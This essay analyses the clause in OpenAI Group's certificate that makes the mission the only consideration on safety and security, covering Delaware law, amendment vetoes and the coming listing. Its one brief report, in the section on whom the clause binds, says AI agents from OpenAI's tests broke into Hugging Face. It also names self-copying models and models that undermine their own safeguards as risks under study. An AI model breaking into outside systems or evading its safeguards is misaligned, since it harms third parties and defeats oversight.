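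The standard is the same in all three, since "solely" and "only" mean the same thing. A press release cannot add to a director's duties, so the extra words in this one don't change the standard. They might otherwise have mattered if an OpenAI model caused harm in another company's hands. Microsoft, for example, can sell products based on OpenAI's AGI independently until 2032. The two passages that appear only in the certificate matter more.

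The clause's opening words make little sense as an instruction for each decision, because a board that weighed stockholders' returns and then ignored them would be both obeying and breaking the clause. They make more sense as an explanation that the company weighed the three interests once, when it adopted its certificate, and concluded that on safety the right balance is the mission alone. The drafters probably wanted to reconcile the clause with the statute's duty to balance. However, a director who wants to hear about lost revenue before a safety vote could cite these words.

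Under the passage on liability, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties by complying with the clause, and no director or officer is liable for complying or for "facilitating compliance". This protects a director whom an investor accuses of spending too much on safety, but it adds no penalty for a director who lets the share price influence a safety decision. That director would face the ordinary consequences of a breach of duty, and Fried and Reiter note that Article VIII already contains the usual provision sparing directors from damages for carelessness.

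### The trigger and the standard

The clause applies when there is a safety or security issue, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. When the clause applies, the directors must judge the issue by the mission.

Most decisions mix safety with other issues. A release, for example, involves a date, a price, a list of countries and a set of safeguards. The clause governs directors "in respect of" safety and security issues, and a board could read those words narrowly and split the decision in two. It would first decide whether the safeguards were good enough, considering only the mission. If they were, it would then choose the date by ordinary balancing, in which revenue counts.

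The split is reasonable for the price, which usually has little to do with safety, but much less convincing for the release date. If another month of testing would make the model safer, the choice of date is a safety issue, and directors who balance it against revenue are doing what the clause forbids. The Delaware Department of Justice described Jennings's aim as keeping the safety mission from being "diluted" by the Group's pecuniary interests. A narrow reading would dilute it in almost every release, because more time would nearly always improve the safeguards.

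### "Solely"

The old LLC's notice to investors ranked the mission ahead of profit. Under that ranking, the LLC's managers could still choose the more profitable of two release plans if both served humanity equally well.

On safety and security, the certificate bars directors from considering stockholders' interests at all, even when choosing between options that serve the mission equally well. Fried and Reiter correctly write that directors must "ignore (not just balance)" the other interests. This is stricter than the usual description of the clause, which is that the mission takes precedence over profit. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who criticised the restructuring, described it that way in the 80,000 Hours interview, and the name "precedence clause" reflects the same idea.

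Directors cannot forget the budgets they approve or the sales forecasts they see, so "may not consider" must mean that they may not treat stockholders' gain as a reason. Even so, the rule produces odd results in small matters. Suppose two contractors offer equally good protection for the Group's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and one charges $5 million more. Any sensible board would choose the cheaper one, but under the clause its reason must be that the $5 million could do more for the mission elsewhere, not that stockholders would save money. That reasoning is harmless with two contractors but much more troublesome when the money comes from releasing a model.

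### "Any other interest"

These three words remove separate consideration for people the default duty protects, such as employees, customers and communities near the company's buildings. Their interests count only as part of humanity's. Suppose a hospital network has built its patient records system on an older model, and the Group wants to withdraw that model because of a security flaw. Under the balancing duty, directors would have to consider the hospitals' interests in their own right. Under the clause, they would consider the harm to the hospitals only as part of deciding what benefits humanity as a whole, and could easily find it outweighed.

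The phrase also excludes national interests. If the United States government wanted early access to a model for military use, directors could consider whether that would make the world safer, but they could not count American advantage as a benefit in itself. This may already be a practical question, because Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

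The directors must also ignore the Foundation's own finances, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the clause makes no exception for stockholders that give their money away. This matters because the Foundation holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the Group's shares rise at least tenfold in value over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might bias the SSC's judgement of new models.

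### Whom the clause binds

The clause applies to the Group's board, but according to the California memorandum it also covers "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members "in their capacities as such". This is strange because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, and a company's certificate does not normally set rules for another organisation's committee. The SSC's members also already owe their duties to the mission.

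One explanation is that the reference determines when the clause applies. If the SSC orders a delay, the matter is a safety issue by definition, and the Group's directors cannot treat it as a commercial question and consider the lost sales. Not For Private Gain reads the clause this way, as do Fried and Reiter.

The reference probably also protects the committee from investors. In Delaware, a controlling stockholder that blocks a company's plans can owe fiduciary duties to the company and its other stockholders, and Fried and Reiter think the Foundation may be in this position. An investor could then claim that the SSC had wronged the Group by halting a profitable release. But the Group's certificate makes the mission its only concern on safety, so a committee that acted for the mission probably would not have wronged the Group.

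The words "in their capacities as such" are there because the same people hold several posts. In November 2025 the SSC consisted of Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Seligman could vote on a model's safeguards as an SSC member and again as a Group director, then vote on the model's price as a Group director. She would have to ignore stockholders' returns when voting on safeguards but consider them when voting on price.

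The memorandum sensibly requires members of both boards to take annual training on their duties. But it describes the purpose as ensuring that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is true of the Foundation's board, and of the Group's board only on safety and security matters. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, and they should explain the law more precisely than the memorandum does.

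The clause mentions officers only to protect them from liability, and it does not mention other employees. Yet officers and employees make most of the safety decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, a Safety Advisory Group determines which risks to test for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. People even further from the board can make decisions about security incidents. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the break-in.

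The clause arguably binds employees too. Officers run a company under its board's direction, and a board cannot delegate discretion it does not have. If the directors may not consider revenue when they judge a model's safeguards, they may not appoint a vice president to consider it for them. But the charter mentions officers where it protects them and leaves them out of this command. The default balancing duty also covers a PBC's management, and it seems to govern anyone the clause does not reach.

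The clause probably binds employees only through the board. Directors who knowingly let staff trade safety for sales would be failing in their own duty, but a manager who made such a trade once, without telling them, would not have breached the clause. This is a serious gap, because many of the staff own stock. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* article that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission.

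The board could close most of the gap by adopting a policy that applies the mission-only standard to everyone who makes safety decisions. The Group's Corporate Governance Guidelines would be a good place for it, since the Group cannot amend them without the Foundation's written approval.

Stockholders are free to pursue their own interests, so investors other than the Foundation could use their limited power to remove directors over a safety delay that cost the investors money. Fried and Reiter consider this power weak because the Foundation could immediately replace those directors with people who share their views. Knowing they could be removed would still make directors uncomfortable before a vote.

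### One release under three rules

To compare the rules, suppose the Group has finished a model. Releasing it now instead of in six weeks would earn an extra $900 million. Spending those six weeks on its safeguards would cut the chance of serious misuse, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in several countries, from 2% to 0.5%.

**Stockholder value.** Waiting removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, which is worth $900 million to stockholders only if the attack would cost the company at least $60 billion ($900 million ÷ 1.5%). The directors may count lawsuits, lost customers and tougher regulation, but they may count harm to patients only to the extent that it would hurt the company. Few corporate disasters have cost close to $60 billion, so on these figures an early release is better for stockholders. A board that preferred to wait could still defend its decision by arguing that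 the company's long-term reputation was at stake.

Under balancing, the directors may count harm to patients directly, along with the stockholders' $900 million, the wishes of customers who want the model soon, and the mission. If they treated a dollar of harm to the public like a dollar of profit, the break-even figure would still be $60 billion, but it would include damage to everyone.

Nothing requires the directors to weigh the three interests equally. Fried and Reiter point out that they could give profit 20% of the weight and each of the other two interests 40%. If the harm counts under one of those two, each dollar of it then weighs twice as much as a dollar of profit, and the break-even figure falls to $30 billion. A board that gave profit 80% and the others 10% each would wait only if the possible catastrophe would cost $480 billion or more.

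If the directors consider only the mission, they ignore the $900 million. They compare a lower chance of the attack with the good that the model would do in six weeks, such as helping doctors reach a diagnosis or helping engineers fix software flaws before criminals find them. They may also ask what an attacker would do if the Group waited. If a competitor already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards, the attacker may use that one, and the delay would reduce the world's risk by less than 1.5 points. This consideration doesn't involve money, and the clause allows it.

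So the clause does not require the board to wait. If the model would probably save more lives in those six weeks than the attack would be expected to take, the directors could release it and still comply with the clause. They could not count the $900 million as a reason to release it.

The $900 million is some evidence of how much access would benefit humanity, since customers are part of humanity and six weeks of access must be worth at least that much to them if they would pay it. But the price shows only what people with money will pay, and it leaves out patients who never bought anything. A board that used revenue as its main measure of humanity's benefit would still be balancing profit against safety.

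### Revenue as a means to the mission

A more serious difficulty arises when directors treat money as a means to the mission. The clause plainly forbids them to vote for the early release because it would make stockholders $900 million richer. But they could cast the same vote because the $900 million would pay for computing power and safety research, without which a less careful rival would take the lead, and they can then sincerely say that they considered only the mission.

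OpenAI writes on its website that the new structure ensures that its mission and commercial success "advance together". Shortly after the restructuring, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told members of the OpenAI Forum, its online community, that access to computing power was the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI. In its account of the event, OpenAI added that the company's success "directly strengthens the public good". If its success always did so, the charter's clause on mission precedence would have no effect, because profit and the mission would never conflict in a safety decision.

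The best argument for allowing this reasoning is that no organisation can make safety decisions without it. A board that could not consider cost in any form would have to approve every safety measure that did some good, however small, until the company ran out of money. It would then have no safety researchers and no influence over anyone else's models. The clause can also be read to allow this reasoning, because it excludes the *interests* of stockholders and others, and a fact about the Group's bank balance is not an interest. The mission itself includes "conducting and/or funding" research, which costs money.

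A board that ignores money and staff entirely can harm the mission it is trying to protect. This issue came up at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. According to Fried and Reiter, Kwon told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was on his way back. Several of the most safety-minded researchers later left and started competing companies, so OpenAI may have ended up less safe.

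The argument against such a broad permission is that it would leave nothing of the prohibition. Any revenue can buy computing power, any delay can help a rival, and any rival can be called less careful. The Group's directors could justify almost any release by predicting that its revenue would help humanity in the long run, just as directors of an ordinary company can defend safety spending as good for stockholders in the long run. Jennings and Bonta would then have secured only a change in the words directors use to justify their decisions.

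The argument about rivals also assumes that OpenAI has to be in front. The mission does not depend on the company's survival, so the director who replied to Kwon interpreted it correctly, though the reply alarmed investors. A board that treats OpenAI's lead as indispensable also has to explain why the stop-and-assist commitment in the OpenAI Charter does not apply.

On balance, directors should be able to consider money as a means, because the alternative is unworkable. But the clause makes sense only if they have to show how the money would serve the mission. "Revenue supports our mission" is too general, since it is true of every sale. The directors should be able to name what the money would buy, why the mission needs it and why it has to come from this release. In the invented case, they would have to identify a piece of safety work, or a loss of ground to a particular rival, that depends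 on six weeks of sales. That will seldom be easy for a company that has raised as much as the Group.

A related argument is that the Group's directors may consider the cures that higher profits would help the Foundation pay for. Higher profits make the Foundation's shares more valuable, and it has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. If the whole $900 million were profit, the Foundation's 26% stake at the time of the restructuring would give it a claim on about $234 million.

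The directors probably could not consider the Foundation's financial interest on the ground that it is a charity. The clause excludes the pecuniary interests of all stockholders, and the attorneys general knew that the largest charity involved was also a stockholder. Directors who sit on both boards also have a personal reason to favour the argument. Fried and Reiter observe that these directors can steer the Foundation's money to causes they like, which gives them some reason to protect the Group's profits.

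### What would expose a pretext

If the directors cited the mission to justify a decision they had made for financial reasons, a single document would seldom show it. A lawyer can easily keep the word "revenue" out of the minutes, and directors who already know the revenue forecast can consider it without mentioning it. Checking whether the stated reason fits the facts would give better evidence.

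If the Group needed $900 million for safety research, it should not matter where the money came from. A board that never asked whether the company could borrow it, raise it from investors or take it from another budget probably wanted the sales. The research also looks like an excuse if most of the money later went on bonuses or marketing.

The claim about a rival can also be checked. The directors should have known which company they were worried about, what it was about to release and how its safeguards compared with the Group's. They should have considered offering help instead of racing. If the papers they were given described every competitor as reckless without evidence, the claim deserves little weight.

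Timing is another clue to whether the directors considered financial interests. A release that moves forward just before a funding round needs a better explanation than one that does not, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. It would be especially damaging if executives told investors that a launch had met a sales target after the board had recorded that the launch was necessary for humanity.

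All of this depends on records made at the time. Not For Private Gain hopes that the attorneys general will require them for important decisions such as model releases, showing that the SSC "solely and effectively considered the charitable mission". Records of several decisions would be more useful than a perfect record of one, because they could show a pattern. If money is considered as a means to the mission, it should sometimes favour caution, because a disaster would also deprive the Group of the funds and trust it needs. If the board cited revenue whenever it wanted to release a model early but never when it considered a delay, a judge or an attorney general would have good reason to doubt that it had been considering the mission.

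## Whether Delaware law allows the clause, and how it could be changed

Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances three interests. The precedence clause requires the Group's board to consider only one of them on safety and security issues. No court has ruled on whether a certificate can impose that requirement.

The question could reach a court if the board held back a model, the shares fell, and an investor sued, arguing that the directors had broken the statute by ignoring stockholders. Directors could also raise it as a defence. If the Foundation accused them of releasing a dangerous model for the money, they might reply that the statute required them to take money into account. That would be worse for the mission than an investor's suit, because anyone who wanted to avoid the clause could argue that it had never been valid.

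### The case for the clause

The California memorandum describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)". That section, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, sets the basic rule that a board manages a Delaware corporation unless the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can give the board's work to someone else, such as a stockholder or an outside committee. The board's "powers and duties" under the chapter then apply "to such extent" as the certificate provides.

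The PBC rules are in the same chapter of the Code as section 141(a), so the exception covers the balancing duty. On this argument, a certificate can require the board to balance when it sets prices but not when it deals with safety. The clause's odd reference to the SSC also fits this argument, because section 141(a) is mostly about giving a board's work to other people, and the drafters may have wanted the clause to look like that kind of provision.

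The memorandum's endorsement is limited support because it appears in a list of representations that, in the California Attorney General's words, OpenAI had "asserted to be true and accurate". Bonta's office relied on these representations without vouching for them. Jennings's statement uses the same phrase. She had independent counsel, so her acceptance carries some weight, but Delaware judges decide for themselves what the corporate statute means.

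Section 102(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, gives the clause broader support. It allows a certificate to include any provision for managing the business, or for defining and limiting the directors' powers, that is "not contrary to the laws of this State". The letter Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this section when it asked the attorneys general for a certificate that would put the mission first in everything. Dorff, who signed the letter, evidently thought a certificate could go further than the Group's does.

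The Delaware Supreme Court read section 102(b)(1) broadly in 2020. Justia's *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* recounts that Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix listed their shares in 2017 with certificates of incorporation that required investors to bring suits under the Securities Act of 1933 in federal court. Matthew Sciabacucchi, a shareholder in all three, sued to have those provisions declared invalid, but the Supreme Court upheld them. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Validates Federal Forum Provisions*, the court described Delaware's corporate law as giving businesses "immense freedom" over how they organise and govern themselves.

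The court also considered section 115, a more specific rule about where stockholders can sue. Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court validates charter provisions* reports that the court concluded section 115 did not change the scope of section 102(b)(1). The Group could argue by analogy that the specific rules for PBCs do not narrow a company's general freedom either.

Another argument for allowing the clause is that stockholders consented to it. The certificate is public, so anyone who has bought the Group's shares since the restructuring could read the clause first. Stockholders who came over from the LLC had already accepted a notice that ranked the mission ahead of profit in every decision, so the clause restricts them less than the notice did.

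The best argument for the clause is that it carries out the balancing duty. Its opening words describe the board as "having considered the appropriate balance". Section 365(a) requires the board to balance interests in managing the company's "business and affairs", but doesn't expressly require it to do so in each decision. A board that weighs all three interests on prices, hiring and partnerships, and puts the mission first on safety and security, where the public has most to lose, is arguably managing the company in a balanced way overall.

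### The case against it

Section 361 is the main obstacle. It applies ordinary corporate law to a PBC except where the PBC rules impose "additional or different requirements", in which case the PBC rules apply. The duty to balance is a different requirement, so section 361 seems to stop a company from using sections 141(a) and 102(b)(1), which are ordinary corporate law, to escape that duty.

Section 365(a) further weakens the Group's position because it has no exception for what a certificate provides. Delaware's legislature put such an exception in section 141(a) and another in section 365(c), a few lines below the balancing duty. Sections 365(c) and 366(c) let a certificate make a PBC's obligations stricter, for example by treating a failure to balance as bad faith or requiring an outside audit of the company's public benefit. Nothing in the PBC rules lets a certificate drop one of the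 three interests. The Group could answer that its clause is also stricter because it protects the mission more strongly, but the clause does so by taking protection away from stockholders and the people the company affects.

Reading the duty as applying to the company as a whole also has a problem. Section 365(b) refers to "a decision implicating the balance requirement", which suggests that directors balance decision by decision. In the MPower case, Vice Chancellor Cook held that PBC directors need not seek the best price in a sale, because pursuing price alone is inconsistent with balancing. An investor could argue by the same logic that pursuing the mission alone is also inconsistent with balancing, but this would stretch Cook's reasoning, since he was not considering a clause like the Group's.

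Section 141(a) may also be narrower than those who rely on it think. It lets a certificate give the board's work to other people, and the board's duties appear to pass to them too. Under section 102(b)(7), for example, anyone who exercises a board's powers under such an arrangement counts as a director for the rules on personal liability. The Group's certificate leaves safety decisions with the Group's board and changes only what the board may consider, which is hard to describe as giving the work to someone else.

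Delaware's judges have limited what certificates can do since at least 1952, when the state's Supreme Court decided *Sterling v. Mayflower*. The Mayflower hotel company's certificate let directors with a conflict of interest count towards the quorum at a board meeting. The court upheld that provision but held that a certificate may depart from judge-made rules only if it does not contradict a statute or settled public policy. That limit is relevant here because the balancing duty is in a statute.

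Public policy may also protect the balancing duty. Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a later case about Authentix, whose stockholders had agreed to give up their right to have a judge value their shares in a merger. The court enforced the agreement, but said that nobody can waive features that are "essential to that entity's identity". Balancing seems to be such a feature, because section 362(a) includes it in its description of a PBC.

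*Totta v. CCSB* (2022) is the most awkward precedent for the Group. The certificate of CCSB, a small bank holding company, barred any one stockholder from voting more than 10% of the shares and made the board's good-faith reading of that limit "conclusive and binding". In a contested election, the board used the limit to reject a dissident group's votes, and the sitting directors won. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery held that the certificate could not shield the board from the court's normal review of its conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023.

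The statute supports that result. Section 102(b)(7) lets a certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Section 122(17), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, lets a company give up its claim to specified business opportunities, so a director can take them without being disloyal. Neither provision would have been necessary if section 102(b)(1) already let a company write whatever duties it liked. OpenAI's old LLC had that freedom, but corporations have much less of it.

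Investors do not make an invalid provision valid by consenting to it when they buy shares. Sciabacucchi bought his shares after the three companies had adopted the provisions he objected to, and the court still decided whether they were lawful.

### What a court would probably do

The case against the clause is stronger on the statute's wording. The duty is mandatory and has no exception for certificates, and section 361 puts it ahead of the general provisions the clause relies on. *Totta* is less decisive than it first appears, because CCSB's directors were using their certificate to keep their seats, whereas the Group's clause directs the board towards a public benefit that the statute protects.

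Even so, a court probably would not strike the clause down. Under *Salzberg*, a challenger who wants a provision declared invalid outright must show that it can never operate lawfully. The precedence clause operates lawfully whenever a board that balanced all three interests could have reached the same decision, which will be most of the time.

An investor would therefore have to attack a particular decision. In the invented release described earlier, six more weeks of work on safeguards would cost the Group $900 million. A board under the ordinary duty could sensibly have chosen to wait, so the delay would be lawful with or without the clause. Section 365(b) protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement might approve, and a judge could dismiss the case on that ground without deciding whether the clause was valid.

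The word "informed" is the weak point in this defence. Cook treated the word as covering all three interests, so minutes showing that the Group's directors had refused to look at the sales forecast would help the investor. The directors would do better to receive the forecast, record that they had seen it, and base their decision on the mission alone. This is consistent with the clause as long as stockholders' gain is not a reason for the decision.

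If directors who had put profit first argued that the clause was invalid, a judge would find it harder to avoid ruling on its validity, but could still decline to strike down the whole clause. The judge could read it as a ranking like the one in the old LLC agreement, which let profit decide between options that served the mission equally well. This reading would give up the strict meaning of "solely", but directors who released a dangerous model for the revenue would still lose. The judge could also strike only the words that exclude other interests, or hold the directors to the certificate under which they took their seats. OpenAI told California that the clause complied with Delaware law, so it would be badly placed to argue the opposite.

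The passage on liability is the part of the clause most open to legal challenge, because it treats directors who comply as having satisfied their fiduciary duties, much as CCSB's certificate treated its board's reading as final. If a director voted to hold back a model because he had invested in a rival, but cited the mission as his reason, a court would probably refuse to let the passage protect him, since Section 102(b)(7) does not let a certificate excuse disloyalty. The rest of the clause could stand even if a court refused to apply that passage.

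If the whole clause were invalid, the SSC would keep its power to stop a release. The California memorandum requires a contract between the Group and the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security. Section 122(18) allows a corporation to promise a stockholder that it will get a specified body's consent before acting, if the promise would be lawful in a certificate of incorporation. A consent requirement does not control how the Group's directors balance interests, so it avoids most of the problem with section 365(a). The clause matters most for decisions that the SSC never sees or does not block.

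### Who can delete the clause

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, changing a certificate normally takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A class of stock also gets its own vote if the change would harm that class's special rights. The precedence clause is not a special right of the Class N stock, so a class vote would probably not protect the clause. The Foundation also could not block a change with its ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain calculates that a share sale in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to 22.3%.

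Delaware used to make it harder for a PBC to change its purpose. Until 2020, section 363 required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve removing a public benefit. The section now covers only mergers involving nonprofits.

The clause is protected mainly by the Foundation's veto. According to the California memorandum, while the Foundation holds Class N stock, the Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to "amend any provision of Article III". The precedence clause is in Article III, so the veto covers rewording it as well as deleting it. According to Not For Private Gain, the approval rights are in Article IV of the certificate itself, so an amendment without the Foundation's consent would breach the certificate as well as a promise to California.

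A merger that replaced the Group's certificate might avoid the veto over Article III. The memorandum lists a separate approval right over changes that harm the Class N stock, which applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", but the right over Article III, as the memorandum quotes it, lacks those words. In a 1998 case about a company called Avatex, the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a vote on a merger because their certificate contained similar language. A merger to avoid the veto would be difficult to carry out, because the Foundation also has to approve any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually includes a merger in which the existing owners lose control, and it appoints the directors who would have to propose the deal.

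The larger risk is that the Foundation agrees to delete the clause, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. They could propose the deletion as directors of the Group and then approve it as directors of the Foundation.

When acting as the Foundation's board, the directors would owe their duty to the mission and would have to explain how considering profit in safety decisions benefits humanity. They would probably argue that investors would not otherwise provide the money to keep up with less careful rivals. OpenAI made a similar argument when it told Bonta that investors had insisted on a simpler structure. The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, and the veto with it, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board.

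### Notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, which is enough time to ask a court to stop a bad amendment. The notice does not count until it contains every material fact, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

Paragraph 19 lists four changes: a change of control of the Group, a change to the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter", an amendment that reduces the rights of the Class N stock, and moving either headquarters out of California. Deleting the precedence clause alone does not seem to fall under any of them. The certificate defines the Mission in a separate sentence, and the deletion would not change that sentence, the Foundation's right to appoint directors, or its veto.

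Paragraph 7 makes a broader reading difficult. It requires the Foundation's approval for changes to "any provision of Article III", while paragraph 19 requires notice only of changes to the mission. A judge would probably assume the difference was deliberate. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that Jennings would get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would include deleting the clause. But that wording is a press release's summary, and according to Not For Private Gain, the Delaware statement has the same triggers as the California memorandum, except the one about headquarters. Paragraph 11 requires notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but deleting the clause may not trigger that requirement, because the SSC could still halt a model.

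Paragraph 8 may fill part of the gap, because in it OpenAI represents that the Group's certificate "contains" the precedence clause. The Foundation could argue that this was a true statement about the certificate on the day of the restructuring, and that the paragraph includes no promise to keep the clause. The wording supports that argument, since the paragraphs about the Foundation's control and the SSC's powers use "will" instead of the present tense.

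The better reading is that the commitment continues. The list of representations begins with the words "It is therefore agreed", and under paragraph 27 the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. Those terms would be strange if the representations only described the facts at signing. Bonta's office also relied on these representations when it agreed not to object, and paragraph 28 reserves all its rights. If the Foundation approved the deletion, Bonta could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco to hold that it had broken the agreement, and could also argue that its directors had breached their duty to the mission.

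Neither paragraph gives Bonta advance warning. An amendment takes effect when the Group files it in Delaware, and although the filing is public, he might not hear of it until afterwards. He would then be asking a court to restore the clause, possibly after directors had made decisions without it and investors had bought shares on the new terms. The subject might come up at the quarterly meetings with the Group's senior staff that the memorandum provides for, but it would be simpler to add any amendment of Article III to the list in paragraph 19.

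### The effect of a stock market listing

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document that registers shares for public sale in the United States. It had not decided when to go public, and "it may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was telling employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

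A listing would not by itself change the clause, but companies usually replace their whole certificate when they list, partly to remove special terms for private investors. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the Group's certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, so there would be a lot to rewrite. Stockholders would approve the long new document in one vote and could easily miss a change to Article III. The Foundation would still have to approve the new wording. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives in connection with a listing. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the Class N stock and the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

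The listing documents will probably describe the clause as a risk to investors, which would make it harder for later buyers to claim they were surprised by it. They could still sue, and far more investors would hold enough stock to do so. A suit over the balancing duty now requires 2% of the stock, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reports. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough. If the Group then delayed a major model and its share price fell, hundreds of funds could meet the lower threshold, and one of them might well ask a court whether the clause is lawful.

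## What counts as a safety or security issue

The precedence clause covers "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", but the certificate does not define safety or security. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, pointed out the gap in July in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. In a dispute, a judge would have to decide what the phrase means.

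### How Delaware judges read a certificate

Delaware judges read a certificate as a contract among the company's stockholders. They ask what its words would mean to a reasonable outsider, not what the drafters privately intended. *Salamone v. Gorman* (2014) concerned whether a voting agreement gave investors one vote each or one vote per share in choosing certain directors. The Delaware Supreme Court read the agreement as a whole and sought a meaning that gave every provision some effect. If the words, read this way, have only one reasonable meaning, the judge applies it without considering other evidence.

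Words are ambiguous if they reasonably support more than one meaning, and a disagreement between the parties is not enough to make them so. Judges consider outside evidence only when they find an ambiguity, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in *Airgas v. Air Products* (2010). Airgas directors served until the annual meeting "held in the third year" after the year of their election. Air Products, which was trying to buy Airgas against the board's wishes, persuaded stockholders to hold the next annual meeting only four months after the last one, which would have ended some directors' terms about eight months early. The court found the phrase ambiguous, looked at how other Delaware companies and standard legal forms used similar wording, and concluded that directors served for three full years.

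A judge could not settle the meaning of "safety and security" by looking at other companies' certificates, because few of them use the phrase. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon raises a safety issue under any definition. The phrase is ambiguous in less obvious cases, so outside evidence would probably matter there.

Delaware judges are reluctant to hold investors to a drafting history they had no chance to see, so it matters which of that evidence is public. The California memorandum and the Delaware statement have been public since October 2025, so anyone buying shares since then could have read them. The board resolution that defines the SSC's mandate is private, which makes it much weaker evidence against an investor.

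An investor who wanted the clause read narrowly would cite several rules that favour stockholders. Judges resolve doubts about voting rights in stockholders' favour, as the court noted in *Airgas*, but the precedence clause has nothing to do with voting. As a last resort, judges may read an ambiguous term against the company that wrote it and in line with investors' reasonable expectations, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in *Kaiser Aluminum v. Matheson* (1996), a case about preferred stock. Investors who came over from the LLC would struggle to use that rule, because they had accepted a notice that ranked the mission ahead of profit in everything. People who buy after a stock market listing would have a better claim, unless the listing documents warned them.

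The investor's best argument for a narrow reading comes from partnership and LLC law, where judges require clear words before they treat an agreement as removing a default duty. Balancing is the default for a PBC, so the investor would say that the clause removes it only where "safety and security" clearly applies. That could exclude some borderline issues, but it would not limit the clause to catastrophes, since the wording doesn't mention scale. The rule also fits a PBC badly, because the balancing duty protects the public benefit as well as the stockholders, and a narrow clause helps only the stockholders.

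### The evidence for what the words mean

Judges often start with a dictionary. *Merriam-Webster* defines safety as being safe from "undergoing or causing hurt, injury, or loss", and one of its senses of security is measures against "espionage or sabotage, crime, attack, or escape". Neither definition sets a minimum size for the harm, so a seat belt is a safety device even though it protects one person at a time.

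The phrase "the OpenAI enterprise" is also broad. The California Attorney General's memorandum uses it for the whole organisation, for example in the commitment that the enterprise will have conflict of interest policies. An issue can therefore relate to the enterprise without being about a model. The theft of users' private conversations from a server would be a security issue even if no model misbehaved.

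According to the memorandum, the clause applies to these issues "including in connection with" all actions and decisions of the SSC's members. In legal drafting, "including" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. The sentence also covers decisions of the Group's board "with respect to such matters", which suggests that directors can face a safety issue without any action by the SSC. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security, not the only one.

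The memorandum makes the SSC responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model or an AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

The wording about "processes and practices" is an excerpt from a unanimous written consent of the nonprofit's directors, dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked for the consent and for the terms of the contract that gives the committee its approval right, which would show what the committee can approve in practice. Bonta's office should already have the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide it promptly.

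Public descriptions of the SSC's work vary in breadth. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, described the SSC as overseeing major model releases. OpenAI's page on corporate structure refers to the safety and security practices of "all of OpenAI". Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the committee oversees "risk management at OpenAI". He had just joined the committee, so his description is useful, but it does not define the committee's powers.

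The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force when the certificate took effect dates from April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of model ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework also lists areas that OpenAI is still studying, such as models that copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in that version and left it to other policies.

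Each tracked category has two danger levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model rated Critical needs them before the company develops it further. The report also describes safety teams that deal with "a variety of potential risks and harmful content", so the framework is only one part of safety work even inside OpenAI.

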